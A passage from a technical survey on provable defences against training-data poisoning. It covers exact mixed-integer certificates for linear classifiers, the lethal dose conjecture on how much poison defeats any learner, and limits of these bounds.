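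Each training example has a binary variable that equals 1 if the attacker changes it, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the budget. More variables represent the altered features and labels. For a linear classifier with hinge loss and no penalty, a training step on a batch $B_t$ is

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\frac{\rho}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}h_{t,i}\,y_i\,x_i .$$

Here $\rho$ is the step size, and $h_{t,i}$ is 1 if example $i$ has a margin below 1 and 0 if its margin is above 1. The solver cannot work with such a rule directly, so the formulation expresses it as two inequalities on the margin $m_{t,i}$:

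$$-M(1-h_{t,i})\ \le\ 1-m_{t,i}\ \le\ M\,h_{t,i} .$$

The constant $M$ must be at least the largest possible value of $|1-m_{t,i}|$. Setting $h_{t,i}=1$ forces the margin to be at most 1, and setting $h_{t,i}=0$ forces it to be at least 1. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, needs similar binary variables for every unit, example and step. A binary variable for each test example records the predicted label, and the objective counts the wrong predictions. The solver therefore maximises the number of errors directly, which avoids the gap between loss and error that weakened the bounds for logistic regression.

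The method covers two kinds of attacker. One can move the features and labels of a limited number of examples within set bounds, which includes label flips. The other can replace a limited number of examples with any points in a bounded region. Sosnin and colleagues tested only single-layer linear models, with a limit of one hour per problem:

| Data | Training examples | Attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
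| Iris flowers, two species | 80 | Replace 8 examples | Tighter constants and a search for good attacks made the proof much faster |
| Diabetes progression | 320 | Shift 50 responses by up to 0.5 | In the worst attack, the training loss oscillates and does not settle |
| Two interlocking half-moons | 100 | Flip labels | Solver proved the worst case for up to 5 flips |

There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels to flip out of a hundred, and the number grows rapidly as more flips are allowed. With more flips allowed on the half-moons data, the solver still produced a valid limit on the damage, but could not prove that no attack was more damaging than the strongest one it had found. Earlier methods, which compute looser bounds on each training step, gave no useful guarantee on any of these problems.

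The certificate also applies to only one set of starting weights and one order of the examples, so a new random seed would require a new certificate. Each altered example must keep the original's place in its batch. The method therefore covers replacement but not insertion, which would change the later batches. Partition aggregation allows insertions because it assigns examples to partitions and sorts them by their content.

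Sosnin and colleagues do not run the published attacks for comparison, so their results do not show how far those attacks fall short of the optimum. Such a comparison would be feasible at this scale.

### The lethal dose conjecture

An exact certificate applies to one learner and one training set. Wang and colleagues ask how much poison would defeat every learner on a given task. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs $n_0$ clean examples to predict the label of a particular input reliably. Their lethal dose conjecture is that, given $n$ training examples, no learner can still predict that label reliably after more than about $n/n_0$ insertions and deletions. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the clean distribution, and it doesn't specify the constant factor.

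The intuition is that a random sample of $n_0$ examples from such a training set would be likely to contain some poison. Wang and colleagues prove the relationship in two simple cases:

- The inputs already fall into $k$ perfect groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of $k$ examples, and poisoning a share of about $1/k$ defeats any learner.
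- There are $k$ unrelated inputs, each with its own label to memorise. Learning the label of one of them takes on the order of $k$ random examples, and a share of about $1/k$ is again enough.

Both cases cover only learners that treat the labels symmetrically, which excludes a learner that ignores the data and happens to guess right.

They also give a general argument based on total variation distance. Suppose that two clean distributions are at distance $\delta$ and require different predictions on the chosen input. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make a sample from one indistinguishable from a sample from the other by changing, on average, a share $\delta$ of its examples. If $1/\delta$ examples are also enough for the learner, then $n_0$ is about $1/\delta$, and the dose, about $\delta n$, is about $n/n_0$.

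This condition can fail when labels are noisy, which appears to contradict the conjecture as written. Suppose a single input has the label $+1$ in 51% of cases. A majority vote needs about 1,100 examples to identify the more common label three times out of four, so in a training set of a million the conjectured dose is a modest multiple of 900. But the vote would be about 510,000 to 490,000, and the attacker would need about 20,000 insertions to overturn it. As the labels get closer to evenly split, the ratio of the required dose to the conjectured one grows without limit, so no constant factor works for every problem. Wang and colleagues also treat normally distributed classes, but they prove only a lower bound on the number of clean examples, which leaves the same gap when an input is almost equally far from two class centres.

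Where the conjecture holds, partition aggregation would be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, because splitting the data into $n/n_0$ parts gives each model just enough examples to be reliable, and the vote then withstands a number of insertions proportional to $n/n_0$. The way to improve it would be to find models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on randomly altered copies of each image. At similar accuracy, the certified attack size roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs. These results support looking for such models, but they cannot rule out a better defence of another kind.

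The conjecture concerns single predictions, and Suya and colleagues warn that it can overstate how much poisoning raises average error. The poisoned points that change one prediction may not affect another. Suppose a training set of 50,000 examples contains 1,000 unrelated inputs, with 50 copies of each. Relabelling 26 copies of one input, or 0.05% of the data, is enough to change its predicted label. But those changes affect no other input, so an attacker who wants to raise the error to 10% has to do this for 100 inputs, which takes 2,600 changes, or 5.2% of the data.
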